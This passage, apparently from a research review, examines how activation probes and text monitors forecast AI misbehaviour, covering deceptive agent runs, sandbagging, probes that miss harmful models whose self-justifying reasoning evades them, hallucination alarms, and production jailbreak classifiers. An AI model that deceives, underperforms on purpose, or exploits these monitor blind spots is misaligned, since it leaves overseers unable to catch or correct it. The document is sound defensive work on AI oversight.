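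However, 13 of the 48 honest runs that the detector had wrongly flagged became deceptive when steered. This matters little when half of all runs are deceptive, but much more when few are. With 20 deceptive runs per 1,000, the same rates would turn about 10 deceptive runs honest and 51 honest runs deceptive. Steering would reduce overall deception only if more than about one run in ten was deceptive without it.

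This calculation is based on only 13 runs. It also assumes that ordinary honest runs react to steering like the test runs, in which the agent had always met an obstacle that tempted it to lie. An agent whose task is going well may be much harder to push into deception. But the researchers compared several steering strengths on the test set and reported the best one in detail, so the 56% is probably slightly too high. Steering with a random vector of the same size would show how many runs change only because something disturbed the model.

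### Predicting an unethical step from the text

*PreAct-Bench* (2026) compares a probe with monitors that read the same text. It contains 1,000 short records of an agent's actions, half of which lead to an unethical action. In one, an agent running university admissions publishes the criteria, adjusts their weights and discusses which applicants suit which professors. Each step is defensible on its own, but the agent is preparing to favour chosen candidates. The monitors read only the steps before the first openly unethical one.

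| Monitor | F1 |
|---|---|
| People | 0.91 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.82 |
| Linear probe on Llama-3.3-70B | 0.77 |
| Always answering "unethical" | 0.67 |
| Qwen3Guard, three sizes | 0.18 to 0.26 |

The probe did better than a constant guess but worse than a smaller model that only read the text. The figure for people somewhat overstates their performance, because the researchers removed annotators with an F1 below 0.3. The Qwen3 models did worse on average when they used a chain of thought. The largest model's score fell from 0.80 to 0.59, often because it judged each step separately and missed the pattern across them.

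This is weak evidence about what a probe could detect in an agent's own activations. GPT-5-mini wrote all the records and Llama only read them, so Llama had no plan of its own for the probe to find.

The benchmark also estimates how the text monitors would perform if 8% of cases were unethical. At that rate, GPT-5.4 raised almost no false alarms but missed 31% of the unethical cases. Gemma 3 27B missed only 14%, but about two-thirds of its alarms were false. No model combined a miss rate of 25% or lower with alarms that were correct at least 70% of the time.

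### Probes trained on instructed lies

Li, Guo and colleagues trained and tested their detector on the same five kinds of obstacle. A deployed monitor will also encounter kinds of lies that its developer did not collect.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) made the best-known attempt at a general deception probe. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and tests the probe further. The model processes an instruction to pretend to be either honest or deceptive, followed by a simple factual statement such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth". The probe learns to tell which instruction the model received. Training leaves out the last five tokens of the statement so that the probe can't succeed by checking whether the statement is true.

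The probe learns from activations before the fact is complete, which might make it useful for forecasting. But in the published tests, it scores answers the model has already written. Its AUROC was above 0.96 on some of these tests, including those for concealed insider trading and deliberate underperformance in safety evaluations. The probe also flagged some completely honest answers, and later work found that it often flagged fiction and role-play.

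Natarajan and colleagues repeated the method with Gemma 2 9B on ten sets of honest and deceptive answers. The AUROC averaged 0.69 across the sets. It was 0.98 in a game where the model had instructions to lie, but 0.37, worse than guessing, on questions that pressured the model to contradict facts it knew.

Training with a different pair of instructions, about dishonesty under pressure, raised the 0.37 score to 0.70. Choosing the best of 23 pairs for each set raised the average to 0.80, but the researchers used the test results to make that choice. A single pair chosen on separate data reached only 0.72.

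Probes trained on examples from a given set reached at least 0.99 on nine of the ten sets. The activations therefore separate honest from deceptive answers within a set, although some of these probes may be using shortcuts. The difficulty is finding one probe that works across different kinds of deception.

### Harm without a sign of conflict

A probe for lying may also miss harmful behaviour that involves no lie. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) compares two versions of a small model that respond with hostility to one kind of ordinary question. The first is simply hostile, while the second begins by writing reasons why hostility protects the user. Haralambiev argues that deception probes detect a conflict between what the model represents as helpful and what it does, and that the second version has no such conflict.

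One of the probes read the last token of the prompt, so it raised alarms before the model had written anything. In the middle layers, where Haralambiev expected the clearest signal, it flagged the first version 96% of the time and the second 21% of the time. It also flagged the original, harmless model 33% of the time, and that many false alarms would make it hard to use even for detecting the first version.

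A second probe, which read the activations after the model's written reasons, always caught the first version and never the second. When Haralambiev replaced the reasons with similar ones written by someone else, the probe always caught both versions. The evasion therefore depended on the exact wording and may not be robust.

The paper also proves that no efficient probe can do better than guessing if the condition that triggers the harm is as hard to predict as the output of a good cipher. It is an open question whether ordinary training ever produces such a condition. The experiments used models with four to seven billion parameters and one artificial behaviour, so they show that this blind spot can exist but not how common it is.

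A developer can reduce the problem by training the probe on what the model goes on to do, rather than on examples of lying. Such a probe can work without signs of inner conflict in the model, but it needs examples of the harm it should predict.

### Estimating the risk of fabrication from the question

Researchers usually call fabricated output "hallucination". A monitor can estimate the risk of hallucination from the question alone, or it can warn shortly before the model produces a particular false name or date. Good results on one of these tasks are only weak evidence of good results on the other.

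*Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (2026) defines the first kind as the total probability of all the model's possible wrong answers. Suppose a model gives the correct birth year 60% of the time and one of two wrong years the other 40%. The risk is 40% for every response to that question, including the correct ones. For a long biography, the estimate doesn't show which sentence will contain the error.

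In an early study, *LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a small neural network to predict whether Llama-2-7B's answer to a question would be unfaithful, using the model's activation at the last token of the question. The network's accuracy averaged 84% across 15 types of task. When the researchers asked Llama-2-7B whether it could answer accurately, its output was almost always "yes".

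The 84% is probably too optimistic for real use. An answer received a label only when three automatic measures agreed on it, which removed many borderline cases. The predictor also transferred poorly between tasks. When trained on question answering, it was right 65% of the time on translation, and in the reverse direction it was right only 38% of the time.

Some of the signal also has little to do with what Llama itself knows. When Ji and colleagues used the activations of another model, Mistral-7B, to predict Llama's errors in question answering, accuracy fell only from 83% to 81%. Both models probably represent which questions are hard.

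He and Jiralerspong also made forecasts from the prompt alone. Their simplest linear predictor ranked answers best for deception and false claims of capability, ahead of their more complex neural network.

### Flagging invented names as the model writes them

Obeso and colleagues built probes that flag invented names, dates and citations during a long answer. The table shows the share of invented items that each method caught in Llama-3.3-70B's answers when false alarms were allowed on 10% of genuine items. The first results column is for semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning varies between several sampled answers.

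| Type of answer | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 39% | 65% | 72% |
| Long medical answers, not in training | 26% | 65% | 71% |
| Short trivia answers | 55% | 86% | 95% |

The probes clearly did better than semantic entropy, and they worked almost as well on medical answers as on familiar ones. But a 10% false-alarm rate per item is high for long answers. If an answer contains 30 genuine names and dates, the probe will wrongly flag three of them on average. If its errors are independent, there is a 96% chance of at least one false alarm.

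The researchers also tried stopping the model and replacing its answer with "I don't know" whenever a token's score passed the threshold. On a set of hard factual questions, the unmonitored model attempted about 80% and got fewer than 30% of those it attempted right. Stopping it made the remaining answers more reliable, but reducing errors meaningfully also removed about half of the correct answers.

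These results don't show whether the probes can flag a fabrication before the model writes it. Each item's score is the highest score of any token inside it, so a probe that flags only the last token of an invented surname still counts as successful. The probes also worked on text from other models, where their AUROC was usually only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on their own model's text. Because a model reading another model's text isn't about to invent those details itself, the probes seem largely to recognise false details that are already in the text.

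### How long detection takes

Itkin's fastest text-based detector raised its alarm an average of 11.5 tokens after an invented passage began, but it caught only 24% of cases. When Itkin counted each missed case as a delay lasting until the end of the response, the main detectors' average delays were between 56 and 66 tokens.

The false-alarm limit of one per 100 good tokens was also loose. Responses averaged about 120 tokens, so the limit allowed more than one false alarm in a typical harmless response. A stricter limit would probably lead to even more missed cases.

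A delay of 11.5 tokens is longer than most of the fabricated passages. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that fabricated passages in the same dataset have a median length of five tokens, and only 9% are longer than 20. Many alarms would therefore come after the fabricated passage had ended.

Itkin estimates that detection could in theory be much faster, because the features contain enough evidence for an average delay of about 1.3 tokens at this false-alarm limit. Adding more text features and changing the training objective did not reduce the actual delay to that level, and Itkin suggests activation probes as one possible improvement. Itkin also describes work by Snel and colleagues, who found that the first token of an invented passage is the easiest to detect, with an AUROC of about 0.8, compared with about 0.5 for later tokens, so a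 monitor that misses the first token may not have a better chance of detecting the passage later.

The activation monitor in *Prediction of Prediction (PoP)* (2026) comes close to this speed. Its score passes the alarm threshold within about 1.2 tokens of the first factual error. The monitor finds 68% of the tokens in invented names, and 72% of its flags are correct. In the paper's example, "The capital of France is Zurich", the score rises sharply near the word "Zurich", so what the paper calls early warning is very fast detection. An alarm at that point could still prevent the sentences that build on the error.

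### Why fabrication may give little notice

A model may commit to a false detail only at the token that states it. Suppose someone was born in 2005, and the model has written "born in 20". It now gives a probability of 40% to "05", 35% to "02" and 25% to other endings. A monitor can report a 60% risk of error at this point, but it can't determine whether the year will be wrong until the software draws the next token, and by then any error is already in the text.

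Other fabrications are largely determined earlier. If a model has no information about who led a study but has already written "The study was led by Professor", whichever name it samples next will very likely be wrong. Obeso and colleagues cite earlier research that found directions in activation space indicating whether a model knows a particular person or thing. A probe that reads such a signal could warn of a fabrication before the name is written, and sometimes as soon as the model has read the question.

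Even then, the warning may come only a few tokens before the misbehaviour. At 50 tokens a second, five tokens take a tenth of a second. The software can stop the model or make it rewrite the sentence in that time, but another model that needs half a second to check the alarm would finish too late unless the software paused the output.

Resampling can show how early a monitor could warn of a fabrication. A developer can take responses that contain an invented name and resample them from before the answer, from the start of the sentence with the name, and from just before the name. If the risk of an invented name is already 90% at the start of the sentence, a better probe might warn there. If the risk is 10% there and rises only at the name itself, no monitor can reliably warn earlier.

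## Deciding whether to deploy

A forecaster's value depends on what people or software do after an alarm. Even one that warns early, beats chance and stays within its false-alarm limit may help very little. Seizure researchers learned this from an implanted warning device that predicted seizures better than chance in nine people.

### The implanted seizure warning device

Cook, O'Brien and colleagues (2013), in *Prediction of seizure likelihood with a long-term, implanted seizure advisory system*, tested a seizure warning system in 15 adults who had two to twelve disabling seizures a month despite drug treatment. Sixteen electrodes on the surface of the brain sent signals to a unit in the chest, which passed them to a device the patient carried. A red light on the device meant a seizure was likely, a blue light meant it was unlikely, and a white light meant the risk was in between.

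The device only recorded at first. The team then trained a separate algorithm for each patient and switched on the warnings only if the red light had an estimated sensitivity above 65% and performed better than chance. Eleven patients passed this test and three failed. A fifteenth had the device removed before there were enough recordings. One of the eleven also had it removed, because of an infection, after the warnings had begun. DiLorenzo, Leyde and Kaplan (2019), in *Neural State Monitoring in the Treatment of Epilepsy*, list the results for the remaining ten.

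| Patient | Seizures | Share under a red light | Share of time the light was red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 86% | 27% |
| 2 | 3 | 100% | 31% |
| 3 | 58 | 56% | 29% |
| 8 | 36 | 63% | 28% |
| 9 | 49 | 18% | 11% |
| 10 | 109 | 54% | 17% |
| 11 | 11 | 56% | 15% |
| 13 | 26 | 57% | 28% |
| 14 | 3 | 100% | 3% |
| 15 | 21 | 71% | 41% |

If the light turned red at random, the share of seizures that occur while it was red would be about the same as the share of time it was red. In nine patients, seizures were at least three times as frequent per hour under the red light as under the white one. In patient 9, they were slightly less frequent under the red light, so it was of little use to that patient.

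Each of the two perfect scores comes from only three seizures. Patient 2's light was red so often that all three seizures had about a 3% chance of falling under it by luck. Patient 14's result is more convincing, because that patient's light was red only 3% of the time. Sensitivity averaged 66% across patients, but it was about 53% across all 323 seizures.

Sensitivity was below 65% in live use for six of the ten patients, although it had passed that mark for all ten beforehand. Some decline is normal, because some algorithms pass partly by luck. A probe that barely passes its final test may also do worse on live traffic.

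Many warnings were false. DiLorenzo and colleagues show two stretches, 33 days in total, in which the red warning light came on before every seizure. It came on 14 times and there were five seizures, so at most 36% of the warnings were correct, even in these favourable examples. Across the patients, warnings came an average of 114 minutes before the seizure, with a range from 5 minutes to 16 hours.

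The implant also caused harm. Cook and colleagues recorded 11 device-related problems in the first four months. Two were serious, with one device moving out of place and fluid collecting around another. Another two serious problems, an infection and a reaction at the implant site, followed within the first year.

### Accuracy without a measured benefit

After four months of warnings, Cook and colleagues found no significant change in anxiety, depression, seizure severity or quality of life. A trial with so few patients could easily miss a moderate benefit, so this doesn't prove that the warnings were useless. NeuroVista's *Seizure Advisory System Feasibility Study*, the trial's registry entry, lists a single group of patients who all knew that they had a working device. Without a comparison group, even a clear improvement could have come from the extra medical attention or from hope.

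For *Embodiment and Estrangement*, Gilbert, Cook and colleagues (2017) interviewed six of the patients and found large differences that an average would hide. Four felt more confident or more in control, one ignored the signals, and another became depressed and said of the device that "it was always beeping and always red".

One patient, Rita Leggett, took a fast-acting drug whenever the device warned her. According to the Miami Herald's *Tiny computer in woman's brain changed her life*, she had no seizures during the two-year trial, down from about three a month. This may be oversimplified, because every patient in the table had at least three seizures while receiving warnings. But she valued the device so highly that her husband offered to take out a second mortgage to buy it.

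She could not keep the device because NeuroVista, the company behind it, ran out of money and ended the trial. Surgeons removed the implants, whose batteries lasted only three years. Her seizures returned. *How I became myself after merging with a computer* (2023), a case report based on interviews over six years, describes lasting psychological harm from the removal. Zhao and Lin (2026) cite the case in *Consent in flux*, where they argue that patients should be asked for consent again before surgeons remove a brain implant.

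The trial provided good evidence that the device could predict seizures in most of the selected patients, but no reliable evidence that the warnings improved patients' lives on average. The warnings seem to have helped some patients and harmed at least one. A developer who has measured how often a probe is right therefore still has to test separately whether acting on its alarms does more good than harm.

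### When acting on an alarm pays

Let p be the positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are correct. Acting on a false alarm costs C. Acting on a correct alarm prevents harm worth B, after subtracting the cost of the action itself. The average gain per alarm is

p × B − (1 − p) × C

which is positive when

p > C / (C + B)

In the earlier example of redoing a passage, C was 1 and B was 5 − 1 = 4, so the rule gives the same cut-off of 20%.

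If 36% of seizure warnings are correct, acting on them is worthwhile when acting on a correct warning prevents at least 1.8 times as much harm as acting on a false one causes. Getting out of a swimming pool easily meets this threshold, but taking a sedative 14 times in 33 days might not.

Suppose each alarm triggers a second check, in which a larger model reviews the chatbot's response at a cost of 1 cent. The larger model wrongly blocks 1% of the good responses it receives, and each of these errors costs 50 cents in annoyance and lost work, so C is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 cents. If a bad response does $20 of harm and the larger model catches 90% of them, B is about $18. The cut-off is then 0.015/18.015, or 0.08%, so acting is worthwhile even if only one alarm in 1,200 is correct. In the earlier rare-event example, 0.8% of the monitor's alarms were correct, which is about ten times the cut-off.

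Suppose stopping an agent on a sound task wastes $50 of work, and a bad task would do $200 of damage. If the alarm comes before any damage, stopping a bad task prevents the full $200 (B), so stopping is worthwhile only when the chance that the task is bad exceeds 50/250, or 20%. If half the damage is already done, B is $100 and this cut-off rises to 33%. When 20 in every 1,000 runs are deceptive, only about 8% of the alarms from Li, Guo and colleagues' detector would be correct, too few to justify stopping the agent. The operator could still use those alarms to start a second check.

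The rule should hold for the lowest-scoring alarms as well as for the average. Suppose an operator could stop 100 agents, each of which has triggered an alarm. Of the 50 alarms with the highest scores, 30 are correct, and of the other 50, only two are. Together, 32% are correct, which is above the 20% cut-off, and stopping all 100 agents gains $3,000. But stopping only the first 50 would gain $5,000, because stopping the other 50 loses $2,000. The operator should therefore raise the alarm threshold until the lowest-scoring alarms also meet the cut-off.

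The monitor also has fixed costs. The objective in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* is the benefit of correct alarms minus the losses from false alarms and the cost of monitoring. In the chatbot example, a million responses produce 80 correct alarms worth $1,440 and 9,999 false ones that cost $150, a gain of about $1,290. If building and maintaining the monitor costs $50,000 a year, it pays for itself only if the service generates at least 39 million responses a year.

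Often nobody can quantify the harm. The operator can still apply the rule by deciding how many false alarms they would accept to prevent one failure. If 0.8% of alarms are correct, acting on them is worthwhile when that number is at least 125. C also tends to rise with the number of alarms, because reviewers tire of false ones.

### What a forecaster adds to a detector

An alternative to a forecaster is a detector that holds back output to check it before release. The detector usually catches more cases of misbehaviour with fewer false alarms, but the forecaster doesn't delay tasks that raise no alarm.

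The table compares them using invented figures for 1,000 agent tasks, of which 20 are bad. As before, a bad task does $200 of damage and a false alarm costs $50. If nothing is held back, the detector's alarms come after most of the damage is done.

| Monitor | Correct alarms | Harm prevented by each | False alarms | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector, nothing held back | 18 | $20 | 10 | −$140 |
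| Forecaster | 12 | $200 | 40 | $400 |
| Detector, every action held back | 18 | $200 | 10 | $3,100 minus the cost of waiting |

Whether the forecaster is better than the detector depends on the cost of holding back each action, which the operator pays on all 1,000 tasks. The detector is better if this cost is below $2.70 per task. At $3 per task, the detector's gain falls to $100 and the forecaster is better.

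Combining the forecaster and the detector can be better still. The software could hold back only the 52 tasks the forecaster flags, so that only those incur the $3 cost. If the detector then catches 11 of the 12 bad tasks among them and wrongly stops two good ones, the gain is $2,200 − $156 − $100, or about $1,900. A forecaster with many false alarms can still be valuable when used this way, because each false alarm leads only to a short delay.

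### Activation probes in production

In January 2026, Google and Anthropic both described probes for live services. In both, an alarm from the probe can trigger a check that uses more compute, much as in the chatbot example.

Kramár and colleagues trained probes to detect cyberattack requests using short prompts, then tested them on several kinds of new data, including prompts of up to a million tokens that contained a short harmful request alongside a lot of code. The table compares three probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model that reads the prompt as text. An attention probe learns which tokens to weight most heavily. The selected probe does the same within each run of ten tokens and keeps the highest result.

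| Result | Linear probe, averaged | Attention probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks missed | 14% | 10% | 9% | 9% |
| Long attacks missed | 99% | 88% | 3% | 6% |
| Attacks over several turns missed | 63% | 36% | 26% | 14% |
| Attacks disguised as stories missed | 48% | 43% | 42% | 21% |
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 1.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary long prompts flagged | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
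| Harmless short security questions flagged | 11% | 10% | 7% | 14% |

The attention probe does almost as well as the selected probe on short attacks, but it misses 88% of long ones because harmless tokens dilute the signal from the few that matter. Keeping only the highest token scores avoids this dilution but can produce many false positives. One such probe caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of ordinary long prompts. Training on long prompts also worked, but it took 22 times the resources of training on short ones.

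The selected probe still missed many disguised attacks and attacks spread over several turns. Using Gemini 2.5 Flash only for the 8% of prompts on which the probe was least certain gave a lower overall error than using Flash for every prompt, though the margins of error were wide.

When choosing their thresholds, Kramár and colleagues counted a percentage point of false alarms on ordinary prompts as ten times as bad as a percentage point of missed attacks. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is an attack. In a million prompts, one point of false alarms is then about 10,000 prompts, and ten points of missed attacks are ten attacks. This weighting therefore makes one missed attack about as bad as 1,000 false alarms, which implies acting on any prompt with more than roughly a 0.1% chance of being an attack. At the table's error rates for short prompts, about 1.3% of the selected probe's alarms would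 be correct, which is easily high enough to justify a second check but far too low to justify banning users.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes an Anthropic system that screens for attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A linear probe checks every exchange as the model writes and passes about 5.5% of them to a second stage, which combines the probe's score with a separate language model's. When Anthropic ran the system silently on live traffic, it flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with a refusal rate of 0.38% for the previous generation. The system used less than a fortieth of the computation of a single large classifier applied to every exchange.

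The 0.05% includes both correct and false alarms, so the false-alarm rate can't be higher. It doesn't show how many real attacks the system missed. The evidence on that comes from people Anthropic recruited to attack the system. In more than 1,700 hours, none found a single method that got detailed answers to all eight test questions. Attackers in the same programme had also failed against an earlier two-stage version without probes, but experts outside the programme later broke that version. The new result is therefore encouraging, but it doesn't prove the system is secure.

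Both systems catch misuse by users who are trying to do harm, but neither forecasts the model's own misconduct. The Gemini probes read only the user's input, and Kramár and colleagues did not test whether a probe could flag a response partway through. Anthropic's probe also reads the response, but its training lets it score the opening of a harmful exchange as harmless if the harm appears only later. This helps prevent false alarms, but it is the opposite of training a probe to warn early. The two systems show that companies can run probes cheaply on live traffic, but they provide no evidence that a probe can warn of deception by the model.

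### A staged trial

A developer can introduce a forecaster in stages, much as Cook and colleagues recorded each patient before switching on the warnings.

Running the monitor silently on live traffic shows how often it raises an alarm and which kinds of use set it off. During this run, the software records every score and alarm but takes no action, and all existing safeguards stay on.

Misses are harder to find. In the implant trial, patients' diaries were a poor guide to their seizures. One patient reported about 6% as many seizures as the implant found, and another reported more than 13 times as many. User complaints are probably an equally poor guide to how often a model fails. Reviewers should therefore read a random sample of responses that raised no alarm, and a larger sample of those that scored just below the threshold. The developer can also add known bad responses to the stream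 and count how many the monitor catches.

Before counting anything, the developer certifies the threshold on separate good cases and writes down the planned response, the intervention time, the occurrence period and the cut-off calculated from C/(C + B). If the threshold changes later, the developer restarts the count.

Reviewers decide whether misbehaviour followed each alarm within the occurrence period. The alarms should be mixed with other responses, and reviewers should not see the scores. Suppose the cut-off is 20% of alarms being correct, and the monitor has raised 50 independent alarms. Ten correct alarms would match the cut-off exactly, but a monitor below the cut-off could easily get that many by luck. To be 95% confident that more than 20% of alarms are correct, the developer needs at least 16 correct ones.

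An operator who acts on every alarm can't tell whether the alarms are correct. When Leggett took her drug after a seizure warning and had no seizure, either the drug had worked or the warning had been false. For a language model, the software can distinguish these explanations by choosing at random whether to act on each alarm or only record it. If misbehaviour follows 30% of the recorded alarms and 15% of those acted on, acting prevents about half of the misbehaviour that would otherwise follow an alarm. Testing reliably for a difference that large takes about 120 alarms in each group.

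Developers can do part of this offline by rerunning the model from the point of the alarm, once with the intervention and once without. Offline runs are the only acceptable choice if the misbehaviour could cause serious damage, but they can't show how an intervention affects users or whether reviewers keep paying attention. To measure those effects, developers have to randomly assign whole tasks or teams to work with or without the monitor, then compare total harm, delays and the share of good tasks completed. *User experience of a seizure risk forecasting app* similarly calls for trials that compare real forecasts with hidden or random ones. A group with random alarms would show whether a benefit comes from the forecast or from extra checking.

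**The monitor needs retesting after every model update.** Many of the implant patients needed a retrained algorithm about every four months, and a language model can change more abruptly between versions than a brain does. Training a model against a monitor can also weaken the signal that the monitor reads. The developer should therefore repeat the silent run and set a new threshold before the monitor's alarms trigger action again. The operator also needs a plan for the interim, such as holding back more output.

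### How much evidence each use needs

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* distinguishes three claims about a monitor, from weakest to strongest. The first is that activations contain information about the behaviour, which requires the monitor to rank cases well on new data. The second is that activations improve on a competitive text monitor forecasting at the same moment. The third is that the alarms are good enough to use, which requires a threshold fixed in advance, an acceptable false-alarm rate and enough bad cases to measure sensitivity. In the paper's audit, the probes for high-stakes requests and refusals supported the second claim, while those for prompt injection and web-agent failure supported only the first. The paper treats whether an intervention helps as a separate question, which cannot be settled by alarm scores.

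The table applies these distinctions to three uses. In *research triage*, researchers use the scores only to choose which transcripts to read first, so a wrong score wastes a few minutes. An *automatic second check* sends flagged output to a slower monitor. An *automatic stop* ends a response or an agent's task without human approval. The table's requirements are judgements, and an operator who faces unusually severe harm might reasonably start a second check with less evidence.

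| Evidence | Research triage | Automatic second check | Automatic stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test data | New prompts | New prompts and at least one new kind of task | The same, plus recent live traffic |
| Comparison | Finds more bad cases than reading at random | Adds to a prompt-only score and a text monitor | Prevents more net harm than a detector with held-back output |
| False alarms | Few enough for researchers to read | Threshold certified in advance; second monitor can handle the volume | Threshold certified in advance; rate confirmed on live traffic for each main use |
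| Correct alarms | Any clear improvement on random reading | Above C/(C + B), often less than 1% | Above C/(C + B) with 95% confidence, often 20% or more |
| Timing | None needed | Early enough for the check to finish | Early enough to prevent most of the harm |
| Benefit | None needed | Second monitor tested on the flagged cases | Randomised trial, including the effect on good tasks |
| After a model update | Check a new sample | Repeat the silent run and reset the threshold | Repeat the silent run and a smaller randomised trial before switching the stop back on |
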